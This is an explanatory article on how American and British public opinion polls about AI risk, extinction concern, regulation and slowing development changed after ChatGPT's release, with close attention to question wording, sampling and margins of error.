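# How public opinion polls on AI risk changed after ChatGPT's release

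## What polls found about AI before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions and requests in ordinary prose, on 30 November 2022. Pollsters had asked the public about artificial intelligence (AI) on and off since the 1980s, and they asked far more often after the release. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group AI Impacts kept up to date until January 2024, covers 45 surveys of Americans, only about ten of which date from before ChatGPT.

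Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of American adults now feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. To tell whether opinion changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, we need to compare that figure with a baseline from a poll taken before the release. Few earlier polls provide a good baseline, and some seem more suitable than they are.

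### The pollsters and their samples

Most of the American evidence comes from four organisations. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research institute in Washington, surveys members of a standing panel of roughly 10,000 adults. According to Pew's *The American Trends Panel*, staff draw home addresses at random from the Postal Service's master list and invite the adult in each household whose birthday comes next, so nobody can volunteer. Monmouth University's polling institute, in New Jersey, telephones random numbers. For its 2015 poll on AI, interviewers reached 703 people on landlines and 302 on mobile phones. Both organisations therefore use probability samples, which draw respondents at random from nearly the whole population.

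YouGov, a British company that also polls in the United States, uses an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to take surveys online. It selects a sample from the panel that matches the population on traits such as age and sex, then weights the answers to improve the match. This is cheap and fast, but people who join online panels may differ from everyone else in ways that weighting can't correct, such as how comfortable they are with technology. Most research on the subject has the same weakness or a worse one. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) found that only 18% of a set of 112 studies used probability samples, while 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments.

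The AI Policy Institute is an advocacy group that commissions its polls from YouGov. Daniel Colson, who also runs a separate lobbying non-profit, founded it in 2023 to press for oversight of AI. One of its aims, according to its launch statement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, is to "gauge and shape public opinion". This doesn't make YouGov's sampling any worse, but the institute chooses the questions, and in its first poll, in July 2023, voters answered many of the policy questions only after reading brief arguments. The institute did not exist before ChatGPT, so it has no earlier polls of its own for comparison.

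### When one poll can serve as a baseline for another

The safest comparison uses a trend question, which a pollster repeats in the same words so that a change in the answers can be treated as a change in opinion. Pew Research Center also advises keeping the question in a similar place in the questionnaire, because answering one question affects how people answer the next.

Even then, some movement between polls is due to chance. The margin of error is the range within which chance in sampling alone could move a result, usually stated at 95% confidence. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, it is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,005 respondents and an even split, that comes to 3.1 percentage points, the figure Monmouth published in 2015. The margin for a change between two polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, so if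 each poll has about a thousand respondents, a change of less than 4.4 points may be due to chance. The formula assumes random selection. Opt-in pollsters also publish margins, but these leave out any error that comes from who signs up.

Differences in wording can outweigh changes in opinion. In late January 2023, 9% of Monmouth's respondents expected AI to do more good than harm. In mid-April, the research organisation Rethink Priorities put the share at 49%, according to AI Impacts' summary. The gap mostly reflects differences between the two surveys. Rethink Priorities polled online, while Monmouth interviewed people by telephone and offered the answer "about equal amounts of harm and good", which about half of its respondents chose.

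Even when polls repeat a question word for word, what "artificial intelligence" refers to can change, which is why Dreksler and colleagues describe AI as a moving target. Someone who heard the term in 2015 may have thought of a film robot or a talking phone, while in 2023 the same person may have thought of ChatGPT. Part of any shift in answers between those years could come from people applying the same standard to a different thing.

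### From 1987 to 2015

The oldest baseline is a 1987 poll by Cambridge Reports, which asked Americans what effect AI would have on society if scientists managed to build it. Hardly anyone at the time had dealt with anything called AI. Monmouth University later reported that 39% expected more harm than good, 20% more good than harm, and 29% equal amounts of both.

Monmouth repeated the question between 30 March and 2 April 2015, when 42% expected more harm than good, 11% more good than harm, and 43% equal amounts. The share expecting more harm had barely changed in 28 years, but the share expecting more good had fallen by nearly half and the share expecting equal amounts had risen fourteen points. Monmouth's wording began "If computer scientists really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence", so respondents were still judging a hypothetical.

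Most respondents knew little about AI. Although 70% had heard the term, only 12% had heard a lot about recent developments, while 53% had heard a little and 35% nothing at all. Still, 72% thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy, and 54% thought they would hurt the quality of human life. As for particular uses, 76% liked the idea of sending intelligent machines to do risky jobs such as coal mining, but 67% called self-driven delivery trucks a bad idea and 65% said the same of robotic nurses.

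The 2015 Monmouth poll is also the main American baseline for extinction concern, the share of people worried that AI could threaten or end the human race. It found that 44% were worried that intelligent machines could eventually threaten humanity's existence (16% very worried and 28% somewhat worried), while 55% were not too worried or not worried at all. Worry was much more common among people with no more than a high school education (54%) than among college graduates (28%).

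Familiarity with AI was less consistently related to opinion. Among people who had heard nothing about recent developments, 51% expected more harm than good, compared with 33% of those who had heard a lot. The two groups' answers on extinction were much closer, at 47% and 44%. Only about 120 people had heard a lot, which gives that group a margin of error near nine points, so there could still have been a modest difference on extinction. If the 2015 pattern had continued, a public that heard more about AI should have become less pessimistic about its general effects, and no more or less afraid of extinction.

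The one serious drawback of the Monmouth poll as a baseline is its age. Monmouth did not ask these questions again until January 2023, nearly eight years later. A change between the two polls could have happened at any time in between, and the two results alone cannot show whether it happened in the last eight weeks, after ChatGPT's release.

### Britain, 2016 to 2022

YouGov's British series comes closer to ChatGPT's release. It asked people to choose up to three possible causes of human extinction from a list. YouGov (2023) reported that 5% chose "robots/artificial intelligence" in 2016 and only 7% did in February 2022. If each poll surveyed about a thousand people, that two-point rise would be borderline statistically significant.

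These figures are far below Monmouth's 44%, but the two pollsters measured different things. Monmouth asked how worried people were about AI alone, while YouGov gave them three picks from a list that also included nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Someone who was somewhat worried about AI could still leave it out of their three. The YouGov question is therefore a poor measure of how many people feared AI at all, but it shows that very few Britons considered it one of the leading dangers before ChatGPT.

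British support for government planning against AI threats was already rising before ChatGPT's release. YouGov asked whether the government should be drawing up realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI. The changes YouGov reported in 2023 imply that 27% of Britons said yes in 2016 and 44% in 2022, a rise of 17 points.

### Was AI already frightening in 2019?

Several American pollsters asked about AI as a threat in the years between Monmouth's two polls. One was HarrisX, an online polling company, which questioned 1,004 registered voters for the political analyst Scott Rasmussen on 17 and 18 April 2019. According to ScottRasmussen.com's release (2019), 57% saw AI as at least somewhat of a threat to the human race. Local television news covered the result, including KREM in *More Americans becoming afraid of artificial intelligence, poll finds*. KREM's headline was based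 on a three-point rise since the previous November, a difference that chance alone could produce between two polls of that size.

In April 2023, when ChatGPT was everywhere in the news, YouGov found 46% of American adults very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. That is eleven points lower than the HarrisX figure from four years earlier, but fear of AI almost certainly did not fall after ChatGPT came out. The HarrisX poll asked about "a threat to the human race", which is a looser idea than the end of it. It also sampled voters rather than all adults, and its percentages did not include an undecided share.

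That last point explains much of the inconsistency among the early polls. The results for Morning Consult, a polling company, and the Brookings Institution, a think tank, come from AI Impacts' list.

| Poll | What respondents judged | Threat, or worried | No threat, or not worried | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, 2015 | Worry that AI could threaten humanity's existence | 44% | 55% | 1% |
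| Morning Consult, 2017 | Whether AI is humanity's greatest existential threat | 50% | 31% | 19% |
| Brookings, 2018 | Whether AI is a threat to humans | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| HarrisX, 2019 | Whether AI is a threat to the human race | 57% | 43% | 0% |

The Brookings poll found that 32% of respondents saw a threat from AI, while the HarrisX poll found 57%. Among the Brookings respondents who took a side, the share was also 57%. The match may be partly luck, and people without a view might not lean the same way as the others. But it shows how a pollster can move a headline figure by 25 points, without anyone changing their mind, by making it easier or harder to give no opinion.

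The share of people giving the strongest answer varied less between polls. In 2015, 16% of Monmouth's respondents were very worried. In 2019, 16% of HarrisX's called AI a very serious threat, and in April 2023, 19% of YouGov's were very concerned. Most of the difference between these three polls is in the "somewhat" answers, which people with mild opinions give when the wording encourages it. A substantial minority of Americans was seriously afraid of AI well before ChatGPT's release.

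Many people were also optimistic about AI, often while worrying about it. In a 2017 Gallup mail survey, 79% said AI was having a positive effect on life, and 73% expected it to destroy more jobs than it created. When Pew asked Americans in 2019 and 2020 about AI's effect on society, 47% said it was mostly good and 44% said mostly bad, according to Strategic Finance's *The gradual acceptance of AI*. Whether ChatGPT appears to have soured a contented public or changed nothing can depend on whether later polls are compared with these or with HarrisX's.

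### Pew's baseline of November 2021

The best and most recent American baseline for general concern is a survey of 10,260 adults that Pew Research Center conducted from 1 to 7 November 2021. Pew's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* reports that 37% were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, 18% were more excited than concerned, and 45% felt both equally. Concern was more common among Republicans (45%) than Democrats (31%).

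Pew also asked the concerned group to explain why in their own words. They most often cited job losses (19%), followed by privacy, surveillance and hacking (16%) and the loss of human connection (12%). Only 8% mentioned AI becoming too powerful, or about 3% of all adults. General concern about AI and concern about extinction are therefore different, and a rise in one is poor evidence of a rise in the other.

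Pew asked again from 12 to 18 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and found 38% more concerned than excited and 15% more excited than concerned. Pew Research Center (2023) judged these views "about the same" as a year earlier. The 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and the 2022 question to "artificial intelligence (AI)", according to a footnote in Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023). The change probably mattered little. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, tested their own survey with and without a definition of AI on a pilot sample of Americans and got similar answers. Allowing for the wording change, Pew's two polls show that general concern held steady over the year before ChatGPT and through its first two weeks. Monmouth's polls were too far apart to show this,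 and the polls of 2017 to 2019 were too scattered.

### What pollsters had not asked

There is much less polling on policy. A few pollsters, including Morning Consult in 2017 and the research organisation MITRE with the Harris Poll in 2022, found majorities in favour of regulation, but each worded the question differently. There is almost no polling on the pace of AI development. The closest is a 2018 survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), in which Zhang and Dafoe asked whether people supported developing AI at all. According to AI Impacts' summary, 41% did and 22% were opposed. Their question doesn't measure support for slower development, which people who support AI may well want too. None of the earlier surveys on AI Impacts' list has a reported result on slowing or pausing development, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the majorities for a slowdown that pollsters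 began to report in 2023.

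## How awareness and concern changed in 2023

Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Pew Research Center found general concern at 38%, almost unchanged from a year earlier. By early August 2023, it had reached 52%. Polls taken between those dates help narrow down when the increase happened.

### December 2022 and January 2023

Pew Research Center's December survey of 11,004 adults also provides a starting point for awareness. In it, 26% had heard or read a lot about AI, 59% a little and 15% nothing at all. According to Pew's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, only 30% could identify the use of AI in all six everyday examples tested, which included spam filters and playlist recommendations.

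Some worries about AI had been easing before ChatGPT's launch. The Harris Poll surveyed about 2,000 adults online for MITRE in October 2021 and another 2,050 from 3 to 7 November 2022, less than four weeks before ChatGPT came out. All five of the specific worries that MITRE (2023) tracked declined between the two surveys. The share of adults concerned about AI controlling infrastructure such as water and electricity fell from 77% to 63%, about AI creating or spreading social bias from 73% to 62%, and about malicious use from 82% to 78%. The increase in 2023 is therefore hard to explain as the continuation of an existing trend.

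Monmouth University conducted the first detailed poll after the launch, telephoning 805 adults between 26 and 30 January 2023. It found that 91% had heard of artificial intelligence, up from 70% in 2015, and that 35% had heard a lot about recent developments, up from 12%. Six in ten knew of products "such as ChatGPT" that hold conversations and write essays. Awareness grew most among adults under 35, of whom 45% had heard a lot, up from 12% in 2015.

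Greater awareness had barely affected people's overall view of AI. In January 2023, 41% thought AI would do society more harm than good, compared with 42% in 2015, and 9% expected more good than harm, compared with 11%. Answers about jobs and quality of life had also barely changed. Monmouth was still using its hypothetical wording from 2015, so some respondents may have thought the question was about a future machine and not considered ChatGPT.

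The share of respondents worried about human extinction from AI rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in 2023. Most of the increase came from those who were "very worried", who rose from 16% to 25%, while the "somewhat worried" rose from 28% to 30%. The share who were not at all worried fell from 27% to 16%.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain an 11-point rise. The Monmouth University Poll gave a margin of error of 5.7 points for 2023 and 3.1 for 2015, so the margin for the change is √(5.7² + 3.1²), or about 6.5 points, and the true rise is probably between 4.5 and 17.5 points. The two published margins aren't quite comparable, because only the 2023 figure includes the extra uncertainty from the sample's design and weighting. For a simple random sample of 805 people, the 2023 margin would have been about 3.5 points, so the adjustment multiplied it by 1.65. Applying the same factor to 2015 raises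 that year's margin to 5.1 points and the margin for the change to 7.6, which is still well below 11.

The order of the questions is a harder problem. In both years Monmouth asked about good and harm, jobs and quality of life near the start, straight after the questions on awareness. In 2015 the question about humanity's existence came at the end of the AI questions, after a list of possible uses. In 2023 it also followed several new questions, including ones about AI-written news articles, students cheating with ChatGPT, and whether AI needs a federal regulator like the one for drugs. Answers to the early questions, which were asked in much the same context both times, did not change. The question whose answers did change now followed several reminders of things that could go wrong, which may have added a few points to the worry. The reminders did not make people more negative about every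 use of AI, since support for self-driving delivery trucks, which Monmouth also asked about after the ChatGPT questions, rose slightly.

The poll also can't show that the rise began with ChatGPT's release, because nearly eight years had passed since the previous survey. The breakdowns give little sign that news of ChatGPT was responsible. People who had heard a lot about recent developments were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing. Worry rose from 42% to 46% among adults under 35, whose awareness had grown the most, and from 49% to 61% among those aged 55 and over. The margin of error was about ten points for each age group, so the difference between the two increases could be due to chance.

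### The warnings of spring 2023

AI became a far bigger public issue between March and May. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model than the one behind the original ChatGPT. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than a thousand technology leaders had signed it by early April.

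The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a shorter and more alarming text on 30 May. Its single sentence called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signatories. Through newspaper coverage, people who had never used a chatbot could now learn that the technology's makers thought it might cause human extinction.

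On 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the open letter, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) reports that 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Critics soon objected to the survey, which had only three questions. Before the question on extinction, respondents considered whether AI would overtake human intelligence, then read a question about the proposed pause that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity".

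In response to the criticism, YouGov ran another poll of 1,000 adult citizens between 7 and 11 April. It moved the question about the pause after the one on extinction and removed the question about AI overtaking human intelligence. YouGov first asked respondents how likely humanity was to die out at all, then asked about nine possible causes, including AI. Respondents could answer that extinction by AI was impossible, and 10% did. The total was again 46%.

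The match is reassuring, but question order may still have made a difference, because YouGov changed several things at once and their effects may have offset each other. Removing the mention of profound risks should have lowered concern, while asking about a list of ways humanity could end may have raised it. There is some evidence for the second effect, since only 43% were concerned about human extinction in general when asked before YouGov mentioned any particular cause. One in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes, including an alien invasion. AI ranked fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%).

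The April figure does not show a fall from Monmouth's 55% in January, because Monmouth, like HarrisX in 2019, asked only about a threat. Monmouth found more worry among older people, whereas in YouGov's second poll 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, against 30% of those aged 65 and over. The young people in YouGov's sample were also far more concerned about extinction in general. That may reflect who joins an online panel, or how they answer, so the age breakdown is less reliable than the total. YouGov had not asked Americans the same question before April, so its results show how widespread the fear was then, but not whether it had grown.

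The better evidence that concern grew comes from Britain. When YouGov repeated its question about the likely causes of human extinction in 2023, 17% picked robots or AI, up from 7% in February 2022. *Likelihood of various human extinction events* reports that YouGov surveyed 2,076 adults on 31 May and 1 June. The Center for AI Safety had published its statement the day before the survey began, so respondents answered while the warning was fresh. Chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about two points with samples of this size.

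When YouGov (2022) asked 1,747 British adults the same question from 21 to 23 January 2022, 7% chose AI and 43% chose nuclear war. By June 2023 nuclear war had reached 55%, yet YouGov reported that AI was the only cause to have risen since February 2022. If the figures and that report are both right, nuclear war must have risen in the few weeks between the January and February polls, around the time Russia invaded Ukraine. Concern about a danger that is heavily covered in the news can apparently rise by ten points or more within weeks. AI's gain could have been just as sudden, and some of it might have been temporary.

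More Britons named AI as a possible cause of human extinction, but the share who thought an extinction event likely in their own lifetime stayed between 9% and 11%. In a separate survey that YouGov reported alongside these results, only 17% said their first thoughts about AI were about its apocalyptic potential, while 52% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs and society.

### General concern by the summer

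Pew Research Center asked 11,201 adults its question about AI in daily life between 31 July and 6 August 2023. Its *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that 52% were more concerned than excited, up 14 points since December 2022. With samples this large, sampling error alone would account for little more than one point. TechNewsWorld's *Pew Finds More Americans Worried About AI Than Excited by It* quotes a Pew researcher calling the change "a notable shift in public opinion", which seems fair. The change is also the best-measured of the year, because Pew used the same wording and the same kind of probability sample both times, less than eight months apart.

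The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 15% to 10%, too small a drop to account for most of the increase in concern. The share who felt both equally fell further, from 46% to 36%. Awareness grew more slowly than concern. By August, 33% had heard a lot about AI, up seven points from December, and another 56% had heard a little.

Even so, people who were mainly concerned about AI did not necessarily object to every use of it. 49% of the public thought AI helped more than it hurt when people looked for products and services online, and only 15% thought it hurt more. Privacy was the main exception, with 53% saying that AI hurt more than it helped. On each of the eight uses that Pew listed, between 35% and 49% weren't sure, so many Americans had evidently become uneasy about AI in general before they had a view of its particular uses.

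Other pollsters found a similar shift using different questions. The Harris Poll repeated its survey for MITRE from 13 to 17 July 2023. According to MITRE's *Public Trust in AI Technology Declines Amid Release of Consumer AI Tools* (2023), 39% of adults believed today's AI was safe and secure, down from 48% the previous November. The November poll finished just before ChatGPT's release, so this comparison is timed more closely to the launch than any other American one. Its weakness is that both surveys ran online.

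Morning Consult asked a broader question in polls for Stevens Institute of Technology, a New Jersey university. The university's *Stevens TechPulse Report* (2021) found that in September 2021, 48% thought the positives of greater AI adoption outweighed the negatives, while 29% thought the opposite. By late April 2023, those shares were 38% and 36%, according to Morning Consult's *TechPulse 2023* (2023). Each poll had about 2,200 respondents and a margin of error of two points, so the ten-point fall is far too large to be sampling noise. Views of specific benefits also worsened. For example, the share expecting a larger role for AI to be good for national security fell from 37% to 30%, according to the university's *TechPulse Report* (2023).

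In the Stevens polls, Americans became more pessimistic about the balance of AI's benefits and harms between 2021 and 2023, but they didn't feel better informed or change their expectations of how the technology would develop. In both years, 47% said they knew a little about AI and 52% thought it likely that AI would become smarter than humans. The share who thought that humans would probably be unable to control it was 51% in 2021 and 50% in 2023.

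A Swiss study partly avoids the problem that what people mean by "AI" keeps changing. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. Both times they told respondents to think of existing systems, such as voice assistants and facial recognition, not the superhuman machines of science fiction. They then asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions, from spotting fake news to releasing a prisoner.

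Averaged over the seven, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and the share wanting humans alone to decide, without even advice from AI, rose from 18% to 26%. Milder disapproval stayed about level, so the change was mainly an increase in outright rejection. The study shows that people became more opposed to uses of AI that had little to do with writing essays, but Baumann and colleagues say it does not establish a cause. Respondents may still have had ChatGPT in mind, despite their instructions.

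The Swiss and American results differ on whose views changed most. In Switzerland, university graduates' views stayed fairly steady while people with less education became more critical. In the Stevens polls, the fall was 17 points among Americans with a degree and nine among those without one. Any explanation based on education, such as graduates understanding the technology better, has to account for both findings.

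In Britain, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Public attitudes to data and AI* compares online samples of more than 4,000 adults from the summer of 2022 and August 2023. In 2023, more people said they understood AI, and more expected its net effect on society to be negative. Many also recognised existential risks. The centre, then a UK government body, thought this was probably due to publicity in the preceding months, but the survey did not test that explanation.

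### When opinion moved

The table sets the polls beside the main events, in order of date.

| Date | Event or poll | Change from the earlier poll |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT released | |
| 12–18 December | Pew Research Center | General concern 38%, up 1 point since November 2021 |
| 26–30 January 2023 | Monmouth University Poll | More harm than good 41%, down 1 since 2015; extinction concern 55%, up 11 |
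| 14 March | GPT-4 released | |
| 22 March | Open letter on a pause | |
| 3 April and 7–11 April | YouGov, United States | Extinction concern 46% in both polls; no baseline |
| 25–27 April | Morning Consult for Stevens | Positives outweigh negatives 38%, down 10 since September 2021 |
| 30 May | Center for AI Safety statement | |
| 31 May–1 June | YouGov, Britain | AI a likely cause of extinction 17%, up 10 since February 2022 |
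| 13–17 July | MITRE and Harris Poll | AI safe and secure 39%, down 9 since November 2022 |
| 31 July–6 August | Pew Research Center | General concern 52%, up 14 since December 2022 |

General concern among Americans rose between Pew's surveys of mid-December 2022 and the start of August 2023. The ten-point fall in the Stevens polls could have happened at any time after September 2021, but most of it probably came in the first four months of 2023, because Pew's measure was flat until December 2022 and MITRE's specific worries were easing until November 2022. If so, opinion had soured a good deal before the extinction statement of 30 May. This sequence is likely but not established, because it assumes that answers to different questions moved together.

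The rise in concern about extinction is harder to date. Monmouth had already recorded a rise in January, before GPT-4, the open letter or the statement, so those events cannot have caused it. In Britain the increase came later, between February 2022 and the beginning of June 2023, and the last poll coincided with the most prominent warning. American opinion in the spring may have followed the British pattern, but Monmouth asked its question before the warnings and YouGov asked a different one after they began, so there is no way to measure how much the warnings added to people's fear.

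## Support for regulation and for slower development

Most Americans favoured regulating AI years before ChatGPT. In a 2017 Morning Consult poll, 71% supported national regulations on AI and 67% supported international ones, according to AI Impacts. In early November 2022, 82% said AI should be regulated in a Harris Poll survey for MITRE. A large majority for regulation in 2023 therefore doesn't by itself show that opinion changed. Only a few pollsters asked about policy in the same words before and after the release.

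### Questions repeated after ChatGPT

The steepest rise was in Britain. In 2023, YouGov found that 64% of Britons wanted the government to draw up contingency plans for threats from robots and AI. Support had risen from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022, then rose another 20 points in little more than a year. As with Britons' growing concern about extinction, part of this increase may have been a passing reaction to the news. About as many Britons wanted plans for meteorites (62%), and far more wanted them for nuclear threats (88%) and pandemics (87%). A contingency plan doesn't restrict any company, so these answers are only indirect evidence of support for regulation. In a separate YouGov survey, 68% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

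The Centre for the Governance of AI repeated a broader question, on whether AI "is a technology that requires careful management". *Preliminary Survey Results* (Dreksler, McCaffary et al., 2023) reports that 91% of Americans agreed in January and February 2023, up from 83% in 2018. The share who "totally" agreed rose from 52% to 71%. In ten European countries, 92% agreed, up from 88% in a 2017 European Union survey that asked about "AI and robots". The share who totally agreed rose from 53% to 68%. The difference in wording probably mattered little, because Americans in 2018 gave similar answers whether the question was about AI, robots or both.

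Hardly anyone would argue for careless management, and Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that the question invites agreement. That makes the 91% hard to interpret, but it doesn't explain why the figure rose. In the United States, the share answering "don't know" fell by six points, so much of the eight-point rise may have come from people forming an opinion for the first time. The share in total agreement rose by 19 points, which is too much for new opinions alone to explain and suggests that people who already agreed came to feel more strongly. The increase came before GPT-4, the open letter on a pause and the extinction statement, but the American baseline was more than four years old, so some of the change could also predate ChatGPT.

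MITRE's polls from November 2022 and July 2023 offer the closest comparison in time. By July, 81% of Americans thought industry should invest more in "AI assurance", meaning checks that a system works as intended without unacceptable risks. According to MITRE, that was 11 points more than in November. Support for regulation changed less. It was 82% in November, and in July it ranged from 78% among the youngest adults to 90% among baby boomers, so the overall share can't have been far above 82%. According to MITRE's *Harris AI Poll*, respondents judged the statement that AI should be regulated "to ensure adequate consumer protection", which few people would reject in any year.

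Researchers also surveyed American county, municipal and township officials before and after ChatGPT's release, with 524 respondents in April and May 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. Most expected AI to create significant risks for society over the coming decades. Democrats supported regulation more than Republicans did, but Republicans moved towards majority support between the surveys. Elected officials follow policy more closely than most people do, so their views may have shifted sooner or further than the public's.

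### The AI Policy Institute's first poll

YouGov polled 1,001 voters from 18 to 21 July 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group founded that year. According to the institute, 72% preferred to slow down AI development and 8% to speed it up, 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, and 76% believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. News outlets reported these figures widely, but there was no earlier poll to compare them with, so they do not show whether voters had changed their minds.

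The institute's announcement gives two figures for the share of voters who believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, 83% at the top and 86% further down. The detailed results on AI Impacts' list support the higher figure, since 28% called such an event extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely. The 76% who were concerned about a threat to humanity's existence also includes 33 points from people who were only "somewhat concerned". Without the "somewhat" answers, the two shares drop to 53% and 43%.

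The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* put support for slowing down at 82%, not 72%, probably because there were two questions. AI Impacts lists one in which 72% wanted to slow development and 12% wanted to quicken it. In the other, asked after respondents read brief arguments, 82% wanted to "go slowly and deliberately" and 8% wanted to speed up. The institute seems to have paired the 72% from the first question with the 8% from the second. If so, voters preferred slowing down by six to one, rather than the nine to one suggested by the published figures.

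On several subjects, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, got answers no more favourable to its cause than other pollsters did. Ipsos, a commercial polling company, found in June 2023 that 83% of respondents did not trust AI companies to develop the technology responsibly, compared with 82% in the institute's polling. In April, 74% of Ipsos's respondents supported requiring AI developers to obtain licences or certifications, and 12% were opposed. The institute reported that 64% supported and 13% opposed its own proposal, which combined licences with safety evaluations and independent audits. Its respondents had read brief arguments first, which may have made some of them more hesitant.

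### Support for a federal agency

Two polls in 2023 asked about much the same policy and found similar support but very different opposition, which shows how the choice of answers can alter a poll's results. In January, the Monmouth University Poll found 55% in favour of a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 41% against. In July, the AI Policy Institute found 56% in favour of a federal agency, 14% against and 30% unsure, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*.

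Monmouth's interviewers gave people a choice between "favor" and "oppose", and only 4% volunteered that they didn't know. The institute's respondents could say they were unsure, and many people with weak objections apparently did. It may also have contributed that Monmouth telephoned adults before the warnings of spring 2023, while the institute polled voters online after them.

Three other pollsters asked about an agency that year. Public First (2023), a British research consultancy, surveyed 2,052 American adults online in March. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, asked likely voters in March and again in September. Rethink Priorities (2023) used Monmouth's comparison with the FDA in its online poll of 2,444 adults in April.

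| Poll, 2023 | Support | Oppose | Neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University Poll, January | 55% | 41% | 4% |
| Public First, March | 50% | 23% | 27% |
| Data for Progress, March and September | 62% | 27% | 11% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| AI Policy Institute, July | 56% | 14% | 30% |

At least half of respondents supported an agency in every poll. The margin over opponents is much less certain, ranging from about four to three in Monmouth's poll to four to one in the institute's. Whether Republicans and Democrats agree depends just as much on the poll. Only 36% of Republicans favoured an agency in Monmouth's poll, compared with 70% of Democrats, while the institute reported two-to-one support among Republicans.

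### Slowing down and pausing

Results on the pace of development varied even more. In March 2023, Public First found that 33% of Americans wanted to slow AI development, 39% wanted to continue at about the same pace and 11% wanted to accelerate it. Four months later, the AI Policy Institute found that 72% wanted to slow it. Some people may have changed their minds, because the open letter calling for a pause came out just after Public First finished its poll. But the institute's question, as AI Impacts lists it, contrasted slower with faster development and had no option for keeping the same pace, the most popular answer in Public First's poll.

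In the 2023 AIMS survey by the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to artificial minds, 49% of Americans thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% weren't sure. People can think development is too fast without wanting the government to slow it, so the 49% and the AI Policy Institute's 72% measure different opinions. The AI Policy Institute's second poll, which YouGov conducted among 1,118 voters from 2 to 6 September 2023, found 71% in favour of caution to reduce risks and 29% in favour of avoiding too much caution, with nobody recorded as neutral or unsure.

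The open letter gave pollsters a specific proposal to ask about, a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In YouGov's large American survey of 3 April 2023, 69% supported the pause and 13% opposed it. However, respondents had just read a message in its favour, and YouGov had named the letter's signatories but no opponents. YouGov tried three wordings in a follow-up poll later that month. With the wording that included a short statement of opposition, 60% supported the pause and 21% opposed it. Support was between 58% and 61% across all three wordings.

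Rethink Priorities then ran its own version to test the result. It told people that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, where YouGov had said more than a thousand in one of its wordings, and that other technology leaders disagreed. Support fell to 51%, with 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% unsure. Mentioning opponents had made little difference in YouGov's poll, so the neutral option may explain more of the fall. It doesn't explain all of it, because support was about 67% even among people who took a side, compared with 74% for YouGov's most balanced wording. The AI Policy Institute found 49% in favor of a legally enforced pause and 25% against, but this was a stronger measure than the voluntary pause in the letter.

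Support for these policies stayed roughly level during 2023. YouGov found 58% in favour of a pause in April, 56% in June and 58% in late August. Data for Progress got identical results on a federal agency in March and September, although the extinction statement and months of coverage came in between. These results fit the evidence that much of the change in American opinion had happened by the end of April.

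### Polls in 2025 and 2026

A poll by the Associated Press and NORC in October 2026 found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Scripps News, 2026). *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of 1,502 registered voters polled a month earlier said AI was moving too fast. The Associated Press and NORC figure is 15 points higher than the AIMS survey's 49% in 2023, but this may not reflect a change in opinion, since the two 2026 polls differed by about as much.

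Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides better evidence of a shift. It offered four options for what AI companies should do. In September 2026, 30% of adults chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. The combined 77% is more than twice the 33% who chose slower development in Public First's poll of March 2023. The wordings differ, and the mention of safety may have drawn people towards stopping, but the 44-point gap is large enough that part of it could be a real increase.

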